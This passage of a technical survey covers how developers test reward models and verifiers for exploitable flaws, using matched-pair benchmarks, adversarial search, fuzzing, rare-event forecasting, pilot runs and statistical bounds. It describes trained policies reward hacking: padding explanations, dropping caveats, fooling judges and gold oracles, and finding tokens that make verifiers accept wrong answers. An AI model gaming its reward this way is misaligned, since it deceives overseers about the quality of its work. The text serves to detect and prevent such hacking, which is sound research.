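In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, the largest test of this kind considered here. It has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories, covering false signs of authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers and polished writing that hides mistakes. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good responses. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each response to add one flaw while preserving its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked versions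 average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a judge can't pass just by preferring shorter answers. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

Liu and colleagues ran eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs, counting ties as failures. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Their averages concealed large differences between kinds of flaw:

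| Judge | Average over all pairs | Lowest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 79.9% | 61.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 67.5% | 33.9% |

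GRM-Llama-3.2 ranks fourth by average accuracy but last by accuracy on its lowest subcategory. It usually scored responses higher when GPT-5-mini had removed necessary caveats from them, yet it ranked every pair correctly in one subcategory of broken reasoning. The difference at the top of the table is much less certain, because the subcategories being compared have about 70 pairs each and a gap of five points could easily be chance.

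These figures can serve as warnings, but the pairs have no known probability under any policy, so 21.4% doesn't show how often a trained policy would drop its caveats. A developer can measure how often the reference policy already drops them. Multiplying that frequency by the rate at which the judge rewards the flaw gives the exposure that predicted the first exploit in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

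Passing a pair doesn't prove the judge is safe either, because experts wrote the good response and a weak policy may never write anything as good. During training, the hacked response is then compared with the policy's usual answers, and the judge may score it above all of them even though it ranks below the expert's.

The method is good at covering known weaknesses that ordinary samples seldom contain. Once experts have written the pairs, testing another judge requires only scoring them. But the pairs include only flaws that someone thought of. The explanations written specially for Arunkumar and colleagues' audit have the same limitation, although the researchers did anticipate the padding that later appeared in training.

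### Searching for over-scored responses

A search can find flaws that nobody thought of. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to find responses that a target judge scores high and a second reward model scores low. The second model is an inexpensive substitute for an oracle during the search. Human annotators then compared 50 of the discovered responses per judge with ordinary ones. The table shows how often the annotators agreed that the judge had preferred the worse response. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy against each judge in the ordinary way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

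| Target judge | Responses from the search | Responses from prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

All three judges were among the best on a standard accuracy benchmark, but each had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers containing nonsense, and the third to text without punctuation. Errors found in one judge transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so each candidate judge needs its own search for errors.

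Judging by the right-hand column, the search seems to exaggerate what ordinary training would reach, because its objective has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. To get a lower bound on the worst-case error, the developer has to measure how far the searching policy has moved from the reference policy, which is possible because both assign a probability to every response. Suppose the searching policy has moved 40 nats and the judge is wrong on 80% of its responses. A policy that imitates it 15% of the time and the reference policy otherwise has moved at most 0.15 × 40 = 6 nats, and the judge is wrong on at least 0.15 × 80% = 12% of its responses. The worst-case error under a budget of 6 nats is therefore at least 12%.

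A failed search provides much weaker evidence. Bukharin and colleagues point out that their method misses any bad response that both reward models score highly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested up to 256 altered versions of a text at each of up to 512 steps, and found that smaller searches could make judges look more robust than they were. They report how often a search succeeded and how many steps it took, and a developer can use the number of steps to compare two judges that both eventually fail.

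The search needs no labels, but confirming the errors it finds does, and the share confirmed can vary widely with the oracle. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, human annotators confirmed 83% of the errors, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that responses that fool the reward model may also fool language models used as oracles.

Disagreement between reward models doesn't remove the need for labels either. In a separate experiment with a simulated oracle, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 on responses from the search but only −0.05 on ordinary samples. A developer can therefore use disagreement to find extreme errors, but not to estimate the error rate on the responses a policy usually gives.

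Each search took about 192 GPU-hours on A100s, as much as training the policy itself. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a similar search to train a detector. While one policy looks for exploits in a frozen reward model, a second model learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activity.

If the verifier is a program, the developer can use fuzzing, a standard way to test software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated right and wrong answers for mathematics, tool-calling and coding tasks, and ran them through deliberately faulty verifiers and stricter versions. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool-calling and 56% in coding, while the stricter ones accepted none. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer without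 a graphics processor.

These percentages depend on the mix of answers that Ray generated and are not error rates for any policy. In his tests of existing software, math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text without a properly marked final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on the format the task requires. The jsonschema program accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it could not parse any of them, and a developer could easily mistake this for a good result. Ray stresses that an error rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. His strict verifiers also only approximate an oracle, so the comparison would miss a fault that both versions share.

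A developer can turn a fuzzing result into a lower bound on worst-case error by calculating how likely the reference policy is to produce the string that the judge wrongly accepted. If the reference policy would produce the string once in 10,000 draws, a policy under a density-ratio cap of 1,000 can produce it 10% of the time, so the worst-case error on that prompt is at least 10%. If the probability is e^−100, the string is harmless under any realistic budget, although the judge still has a fault.

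Large training projects already do this kind of screening. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes an agent that looked for exploits in training environments over several rounds of repairs. The developers kept auditing during training in case the policy found shortcuts the screening had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of recorded attempts. But the training system cancelled the reward for every hack it confirmed, so the low rate can't show how well the screening worked.

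### Extrapolating to rarer errors

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts may train on 100,000, and the larger set will probably contain prompts worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict how much worse. They studied whether models would give dangerous chemical instructions or choose to seek power. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model shows the behaviour, then looked at how this probability rises among the most extreme queries.

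Let Q(n) be the probability of the behaviour that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, which follows from extreme value theory under fairly general conditions. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls by a third when n grows tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, Q(10,000) is about 0.2% and Q(100,000) is about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten queries in the test set with the highest probabilities of the behaviour.

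One method forecasts the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. Its forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. Assuming a log-normal distribution instead made the forecast too low 72% of the time. The remaining misses could be large, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude.

To apply this to a judge, the developer would estimate how often the reference policy responds to each prompt with a bad response that the judge scores too highly, then extrapolate to the worst prompts in the training set. A few extreme prompts hardly change the average error, but a policy could learn an exploit on them and use it on other prompts. Labelling could be expensive because judge errors can take many forms, so the developer has to label repeated samples for each prompt. Most of the experiments instead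 used the probability of one specific output, which a model can calculate in a single pass. In the experiment closest to the judge case, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 outputs per query, but they could check them automatically for a keyword.

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with search. A search can find behaviour that is too rare to matter, or miss behaviour outside the area it covers. A forecast avoids the first problem because it starts from ordinary samples, but it depends on the tail keeping its shape. They assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and they do not study distribution shifts. Even if the prompts stay the same during training, the policy changes, so the forecast describes only the policy before training.

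A developer can also measure true quality under best-of-N for small N and extend the curve to larger N, as Gao and colleagues did. But for score distributions like those Yano and colleagues analysed, a curve fitted to the gains at small N would not predict the decline at larger N.

Other methods try to measure rare probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If there are three steps, and each has a 1% probability given the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, but a few thousand samples per step are enough to measure it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling to partial responses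 that look more likely to end in the rare event. A third approach samples from a different model that fails more often, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if this model seldom produces some of the failures that matter, a few samples get enormous weights and the estimate can become unreliable.

All three approaches require the developer to specify the event in advance, so they are most useful after a search or a set of matched pairs has revealed a flaw. The developer can then estimate whether the reference policy produces that flaw once in 1,000 responses or once in a billion. The judge's own score could also define the levels, which would give the oracle responses from much deeper in the tail to label.

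### Short pilot runs

The closest approximation to full training is a short run in which the developer trains the policy against a candidate judge, samples responses from several checkpoints, and has the oracle label them. Labelling 100 responses at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $8 at the price Chen and colleagues paid, though careful human labels would cost far more. The labels give an estimate of the judge's accuracy on the responses the policy produces as it trains against that judge, including the effects of generalization that reweighting leaves out. The judge's error at each checkpoint within the budget also gives a lower bound on its worst-case error.

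The runs by Arunkumar and colleagues show what a pilot can reveal, because an exact verifier scored every response in training. By step 50 of 150, the two runs trained on the sufficiency verifier, which does not penalize padding, were citing more features than any other run. A pilot of about that length would have revealed the difference if the developer had counted citations. An even shorter pilot would have shown that the outcome-only verifier provided little training signal, because it gave almost every response the same score.

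At the first training step, Arunkumar and colleagues' language-model judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731. They expected these inflated scores to lead to hacking, but the true average ended at 0.865, about the same as with training on the exact verifier. They audited the judge after the run and found that it seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one. A developer should therefore check whether true quality rises during the pilot, and not reject a judge merely because its scores are too high.

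The main limitation of a pilot run is its length. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, no policy began to exploit a bias before step 68, so a 50-step pilot would have missed every case. A single run per judge may also mislead, because some judges cause a collapse with one random seed but not another. A quarter-length pilot with Bukharin and colleagues' setup would take about 48 hours of A100 time, so comparing five judges with three seeds each would take about 720 hours.

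Completed runs can partly replace new ones. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when hacking will take over in a planned run, without doing any of its training. It learns the typical course of hacking from earlier reference runs and combines this with samples from the new starting policy. The starting policy's hacking rate was not enough by itself, because some policies that hacked more often at the start took much longer to be taken over by hacking. A developer who has already trained against several judges could make such predictions for the next run by keeping labelled checkpoints from the earlier ones.

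### How the methods compare

| Method | Main cost | Responses covered | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the top-scored responses | Many samples per prompt, with labels for the top share or for all | The judge's top 1/N, for N well below the number of samples | Estimate of tail error, and a lower bound on worst-case error |
| Reweight a labelled sample | One labelled random sample, shared by all judges | The tilt or best-of-N path of each judge, within a modest budget | Estimate, if training follows the assumed path |
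| Matched pairs | Expert writing and review, then only scoring | Flaws that the writers anticipated, with unknown probability | Warning |
| Trained search | Up to a full training run per judge, plus labels to confirm errors | Whatever the search finds, possibly outside the budget | Warning, or a lower bound once the developer measures the distance |
| Fuzzing a verifier | Little computing, plus a stricter verifier or known answers | The generated cases only | Warning, or a lower bound once the developer calculates the probability of the string |
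| Extrapolation | Repeated labelled samples for each prompt | Errors rarer than the sample shows, under the starting policy | Estimate that depends on the fitted curve |
| Pilot run | Part of a training run for each judge and seed, plus labels | One judge's actual path, up to the length of the pilot | Estimate for that path, and a lower bound on worst-case error |

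## Why tail estimates are statistically hard

All of these methods depend on labelled responses, but the errors that matter most are often too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size. Wrong labels, small groups and a changing policy also make the estimate less accurate, some by making a judge look worse than it is and some by making it look better.

### Rare errors and repeated prompts

If a judge errs on a share p of responses, a random sample of n responses contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 labelled responses on which the judge makes no errors. If the judge makes one error, the developer needs about 4,700. The judge's true error rate must be well below one in 1,000 for it to pass reliably. A judge with a true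 error rate of one in 3,000 passes the 3,000-label test only 37% of the time.

The number of labels needed grows with the optimization budget. Under a density-ratio cap of N, showing that the worst-case error is below 10% means showing that p is below 0.1/N, which takes about 30N labels without an error. That is 3,000 labels at N = 100 and 1.8 million at N = 60,000. If the developer labels only the judge's top-scored responses, 29 labels without an error are enough to show that the tail error is below 10% for any N, but the developer has to generate and score about 29N responses to find those 29.

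Comparing two verifiers on the same sample takes fewer labels than certifying them. Where their verdicts agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the developer needs to label only the responses on which they disagree. An 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2% requires about 2,300 responses. If the verdicts differ on 3% of those, the developer needs only about 70 labels.

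These figures assume independent responses. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7, so 3,000 labels spread over 375 prompts give about as much information as 640 independent labels.

Using one response per prompt avoids this loss, but it hides whether errors are spread across prompts or concentrated on a few. For example, the judge that is wrong on 2% of the responses to every prompt has a worst-case error of 32% at N = 16. If the developer estimates each prompt's error rate separately and applies the cap, the estimate averages 28% with 16 labels per prompt, 8% with four and 2% with one. Even a second label per prompt helps distinguish spread-out errors from concentrated ones, because this judge gets both responses wrong on 0.04% of prompts,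 while a judge that always fails on 4% of prompts gets both wrong on 4%.

### How far reweighting can reach

Reweighting a sample from the reference policy works only if the sample includes the kinds of response that the trained policy gives. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two policies, which is about 22,000 responses per prompt at 10 nats. This exponent is accurate only to within the typical variation of the log density ratio. In one of their examples, the divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples, but the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so a shift of one standard deviation changes the required number by a factor of almost 50.

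A common measure of what a weighted sample is worth is its effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th response. It is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision. In the earlier example, reweighting 100 labelled responses raised the estimated error rate from 2% to 42%, but the effective sample size was only 10. Another 100 responses from the same policy would contain none of the over-scored errors 13% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. With four such errors instead of two, it would be 60%.

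For best-of-N with a pool of M responses, the effective sample size is about 2M/N when M is much larger than N. A pool of 256 responses has an effective sample size of about 31 at N = 16 and 8 at N = 64. For best-of-60,000, which has a divergence of 10 nats, a pool of 22,000 responses is far too small. A simulated best-of-60,000 drawn with replacement from that pool returns the pool's top response 93% of the time, so a prompt's estimate depends almost entirely on one label. Even with 220,000 responses, the effective sample size is only about 7.

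Averaging over many prompts reduces noise but doesn't add the responses missing from each prompt's pool. If each pool contains 256 responses, simulating best-of-10,000 from it nearly always returns the pool's top response. Averaging over thousands of prompts then gives a precise estimate of best-of-256 rather than best-of-10,000.

A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of trouble, but a high one can be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a target distribution that gives half its probability to one outcome in a very large set and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. A sample that misses this outcome has equal weights, so its effective sample size is as high as possible. The over-scored one-in-a-million response in the example based on Fluri and colleagues' theorem creates the same problem, because 1,000 ordinary samples would probably not include it.

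Checking the variance estimated from the same sample is also unreliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check will probably report success by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead checking the average share of the total weight that falls on the heaviest sample, with 1% as a possible limit, but acknowledge that their own example defeats this check too.

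A small KL divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of how often a rare error occurs either. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in a million draws and the trained policy gives it 1% of the time. The two policies are only 0.08 nats apart, so a small sample from the reference policy can estimate most averages well. But the sample will almost certainly miss the bad response, and the estimated error rate will then be zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence for such errors is between the trained policy's errors alone and the reference policy, which here is 13.8 nats. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition in terms of a typical error's probability among the trained policy's errors, divided by its probability under the reference policy. The sample must be much larger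 than this ratio, which is a million in the example, so it must contain many millions of responses.

The best remedy is to sample from a policy closer to the target. If a partly trained checkpoint is 3 nats from the final policy, the exponential rule gives 20 responses instead of 22,000, but the checkpoint must still produce the error. Beh and colleagues prove that reweighting cannot reliably improve on plain sampling from the target policy if the substitute policy produces the error far less often than the target.

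### Wrong labels and shared mistakes

Suppose the labels are wrong 10% of the time and the judge is wrong 2% of the time, independently. In 1,000 responses, the label alone is wrong on 98, the judge alone on 18, and both on 2. The judge and the labels therefore disagree on 116 responses, and only 18 of these, or about 16%, are judge errors. A developer who treats every disagreement as a judge error would estimate the judge's error rate at 11.6% and collect a "tail" of mostly mislabelled responses.

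If the label error rate a is known, the judge's error rate is (d − a)/(1 − 2a), where d is the rate at which the judge and the labels disagree. With d = 11.6% and a = 10%, this gives the correct 2%. But the result is sensitive to a. Assuming a = 9% gives 3.2%, and assuming a = 11% gives 0.8%.

Relabelling the disagreements is more reliable. If the developer gets a second independent label for each disagreement and keeps only the cases where it also contradicts the judge, 62% of them are true judge errors. A third label raises the share to 94%. Relabelling takes only about 142 extra labels per 1,000 responses, but it discards about a quarter of the judge's errors. Real disagreements can be just as misleading. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones were wrong.

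A developer can also combine a cheap oracle with an expensive one. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) mentions prediction-powered inference among the methods that save labels. In the simplest form of this method, the cheap oracle labels everything, the expensive one labels a random subset, and the developer corrects the cheap oracle's overall estimate by the average difference between the two oracles' labels on that subset. This removes the cheap oracle's bias but can add noise. With the error rates above, the correction varies more than four times as much as an estimate that uses the expensive labels alone. The method therefore works best when the cheap oracle is wrong less often than the judge.

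Relabelling the responses on which the judge and the oracle disagree reveals none of the judge's errors if the oracle makes the same ones. Suppose the oracle is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 responses, including all 20 that the judge gets wrong. The two then disagree on 80 responses, and the judge is right about all of them. The developer could find the judge's errors by also checking responses on which the two agree. A random sample of 150 of those, carefully labelled, would include at least one of the judge's errors 97% of the time.

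Different language models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In another study they summarize, a policy trained against reasoning judges learned to fool both those judges and the stronger "gold" judge used as the oracle, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A measured rise in quality could therefore reflect an error that both judges share. An oracle that uses different information, such as an answer key or a program's output, is less likely than another language model to share the judge's errors.

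### Taking the minimum of noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 20 groups of 100 pairs, and its true accuracy is 80% in every group. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 72.5%, and the judge will appear to have a weak group when it has none. With 1,000 pairs per group, the lowest would average 77.6%.

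This bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second judge has a true accuracy of 90% in 19 groups and 74% in the last. Its lowest measured accuracy averages about 74%, because the weak group is nearly always the lowest. Choosing the judge with the higher lowest measured accuracy would tend to favour the second judge, although the true accuracy in its worst group is six points lower than in the first judge's.

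The bias is too small to explain some published gaps. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 averaged 84.1% on RewardHackBench but only 60.9% in its lowest subcategory. With 13 subcategories of about 70 pairs each, noise alone would put the lowest near 77%, so most of the gap is probably real.

Sample splitting removes the bias from the reported figure. The developer uses half the pairs to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure it. In the first example, the second half would average 80%, the correct figure, but with a standard error of 5.7 points. The developer may also pick a group that isn't the weakest.

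Shrinkage moves each group's score towards the overall average, and does so more when more of the variation between groups appears to be noise. If true accuracies vary across groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the sampling noise has the same standard deviation, a group measured at 70% when the average is 80% becomes 75%. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can hide a single group that really is bad.

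Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 20 contain the true values. For a group with 80% accuracy, a simple correction widens the interval from about ±8 points to ±12. The developer can then say how bad the worst group might be without having chosen that group in advance. Narrowing the intervals to ±3 points would take 16 times as many labels, or 32,000 in all.

### Refuting a judge and certifying one

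A search can prove that a judge is flawed by finding one reachable bad response, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the judge is good, because that claim covers every reachable policy and the search tests only the responses it tries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. A billion failed attempts leave almost all of them untested, including any that a different search method might find immediately.

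Gupta and Joshi describe two cases where a judge passed one test and failed the next. In the first, a reward model for individual reasoning steps withstood attacks that used its gradients, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. In the second, developers searched for tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to resist them. The retraining prevented all eight training collapses that wrong acceptances had caused, but another search found new tokens that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

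A developer can make a failed search more informative by planting known flaws in a copy of the judge and counting how many the search finds. The search provides little reassurance if it misses half of them, and even if it finds them all, it is good evidence only against flaws of the same kind.

Random sampling can certify a judge, within limits. If the judge makes no errors on about 30N labelled responses sampled from the reference policy, then with 95% confidence its error rate is at most 10% under every policy within a density-ratio cap of N, including policies nobody has thought of. This bound applies only to the prompts, reference policy and oracle that the developer used. Search is therefore better for rejecting a judge, and random sampling is better for approving one under a modest budget.

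### Error rates that change with the policy

A judge's error rate can change as the policy learns to give different responses. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every verifier error rate in the 58 studies they surveyed was measured on a fixed set of outputs.

The verifier mentioned earlier was Qwen2.5-72B, which rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a study in which 15 language models solved problems and checked one another's solutions without an answer key. Weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models could overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, which looked convincing. The advantage of a better verifier, such as GPT-4o over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B,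 shrank when stronger models wrote the solutions.

Average accuracy could hide such a change. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, and that 40% of the weaker model's answers and 80% of the stronger model's are correct. The verifier's overall accuracy is then 79% for both, because the stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. But if the verifier's errors were otherwise random, the factor that multiplies the average training signal would fall from 0.63 for the weaker model to 0.12 for the stronger one.

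Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different points in training. Gupta and Joshi regard this kind of drift as only a hypothesis for verifiers that check against a reference answer. The evidence from training is mixed. In one study they describe, as a policy trained against a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak programming tests did not let through more wrong programs over 800 steps of training.

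Selection can cause a similar change without training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges of harmful content on responses that attacks had drawn from several models. The judges had agreed well with people on standard tests, but on these responses they often did little better than chance. Attacks that generated many candidates and kept the one a judge rated most harmful tended to collect harmless responses that the judge had wrongly rated as harmful. The researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had flagged. This reduced the labeling work but may have made the test unusually hard.

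Developers can remedy drift by labeling fresh responses during training. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, though, and ten independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 40% chance of at least one. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* also mentions anytime-valid methods, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm fixed however often the developer checks.

### The ROC curve near zero false positives

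Even with a fixed policy and perfect labels, results under light optimization may not predict results under heavy optimization. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier's ROC curve to explain why. A verifier that scores answers can accept every answer whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted, T, against the share of incorrect answers accepted, F, for every threshold.

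Suppose a share p of the policy's answers to a question are correct. If a developer draws answers until the verifier accepts one, a method called rejection sampling, the accepted answer is correct with probability

Tp / ( Tp + F(1 − p) )

As the threshold rises, T and F usually both fall towards zero, and only their ratio matters. This ratio approaches the slope m of the ROC curve at zero false positives, so accuracy approaches

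mp / ( mp + 1 − p )

If 30% of answers are correct, a slope of 10 gives 81% accuracy and a slope of 2 gives 46%. With a slope of 1, the strictest threshold is no better than picking an answer at random. Accuracy reaches 100% if some correct answers score above all the incorrect ones.

Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N approaches the same limit. They also show that with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. The slope may therefore limit reinforcement learning too, though a real training run might not reach this optimum.

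Average accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is the area under the whole ROC curve, but the limit under heavy optimization depends only on the curve's slope at one end. In the earlier example based on Yano and colleagues' analysis, that slope is zero for the judge with 87% average accuracy and infinite for the judge with 86%, which is why the second judge does better at large N.

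Low-compute measurements reveal little about accuracy at high compute. Changing the scores of the top-scored one in 10,000 answers affects the result of best-of-16 at most 0.16% of the time, but best-of-100,000 almost always returns one of those answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that any results measured up to a given amount of compute are consistent with one verifier whose accuracy later falls to 0% and another whose accuracy later rises to 100%. If higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct, accuracy cannot fall as compute increases, but it could still level off where it is or rise to 100%.

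The proof shows that such verifiers exist but does not show that they are common. In the experiments, two verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems at low compute but clearly different accuracy at higher compute. The theory covers one question at a time and assumes that every answer is either right or wrong.

A developer can still measure the part of the curve that a planned budget will use. For a few questions, Dorner and colleagues estimated ROC curves from 1,000 scored answers per question, and these closely predicted both methods' accuracy. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 60 of 1,000 answers to a question, and all 60 are correct. The developer has 95% confidence that at most 5% of the answers above this threshold are wrong. Sampling only from those answers raises their probability by a factor of about 17, and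 the test doesn't measure how well the verifier would do under stronger selection.

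## Whether the criterion ranks judges differently in practice

A direct test of the criterion would rank the same judges by average accuracy, by worst-case accuracy over a reachable set, and by the quality of the policies trained against them. No published study appears to have done all three. Several studies have trained policies against a range of judges and compared the results with average accuracy, and a few also computed a measure resembling worst-case or tail accuracy. Even in theory, the rankings differ only if the judges' errors vary in how they are spread across prompts, how large they are, or how highly the judges score the responses they misjudge.

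### The weakest category and human votes

The most direct support for a worst-case measure comes from Frick and colleagues, who used nine reward models to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's highest-scored response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then trained one copy of the model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits a policy to a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, so the policy generates no new responses for the reward model to score during training.

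Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models. The policies scored from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual scale, that 44-point gap means the top policy would win about 56% of votes against the bottom one. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model's 1178, so training against those judges brought no measurable improvement.

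Frick and colleagues compared these scores with each judge's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes about responses from 20 other models. Of all the metrics they computed from those votes, accuracy was the best predictor of the scores. They then computed the metrics separately for six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses. They put the categories on a common scale and rated each judge by a quantile of its six results, trying quantiles from the lowest result to the highest. Lower quantiles predicted better for nearly every metric. For accuracy, the correlation with the policies' scores peaked at 0.80 with a low quantile.

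The accuracies they published show where the improvement comes from:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Lowest of six categories | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 65.84% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.59% | 62.85% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37% | 60.65% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.05% | 60.82% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.00% | 59.00% | 1173 |
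| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.57% | 59.32% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 57.74% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12% | 58.58% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 55.80% | 1173 |

Ranking judges by accuracy in their lowest category, instead of overall accuracy, swaps three neighbouring pairs. InternLM2-7B moves above Skywork-Llama, ArmoRM above InternLM2-20B, and OffsetBias above Nemotron. Each time, the judge that moves up produced the better policy. The correlation with the Arena score rises from 0.71 for overall accuracy to 0.79 for the lowest category.

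This is encouraging, but the swaps are between judges that are almost tied. Their overall accuracies differ by 0.16 to 0.43 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The lowest-category figures are noisier still, with a standard error of about one point for the 2,564 mathematics prompts. A fresh set of votes could easily undo all three swaps. With only nine judges, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, which includes 0.71. The 0.80 is also the best result over many quantiles, chosen after seeing the outcomes. Both measures rank Athene-RM-70B first, so a developer choosing one judge from the nine would have made the right choice with either.

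The categories also overlap, since a prompt can be both hard and about coding. A judge's six accuracies are therefore often close. For Skywork-Gemma, they all lie between 55.8% and 56.7%, so the minimum is less than one percentage point below the average.

The result depends heavily on which categories the minimum covers. Frick and colleagues also published each judge's accuracy on votes where the shorter response won, but left this category out of the quantile analysis. Nemotron has the highest accuracy of the nine judges in this category, at 62.65%, and InternLM2-7B has the lowest, at 45.77%, even though Nemotron produced the worst policy and InternLM2-7B the third-best. Adding this category to the other six changes the correlation between a judge's lowest accuracy and the Arena score from 0.79 to −0.27.

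The likely reason is that the voters like long answers. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with them 59.81% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models do. A bias towards length is hardly an error by the voters' standard, even if a more careful oracle would count it as one. A minimum over categories is useful only if a low score in each category reflects an error that training would make worse.

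The lowest category score measures worst-group accuracy rather than the criterion's worst-case accuracy, because categories of prompts are not reachable policies. The optimization was also mild, since each preferred response was the best of 16 and DPO did not let the policy search for new errors in the judge. Frick and colleagues caution that online reinforcement learning may place different demands on a reward model.

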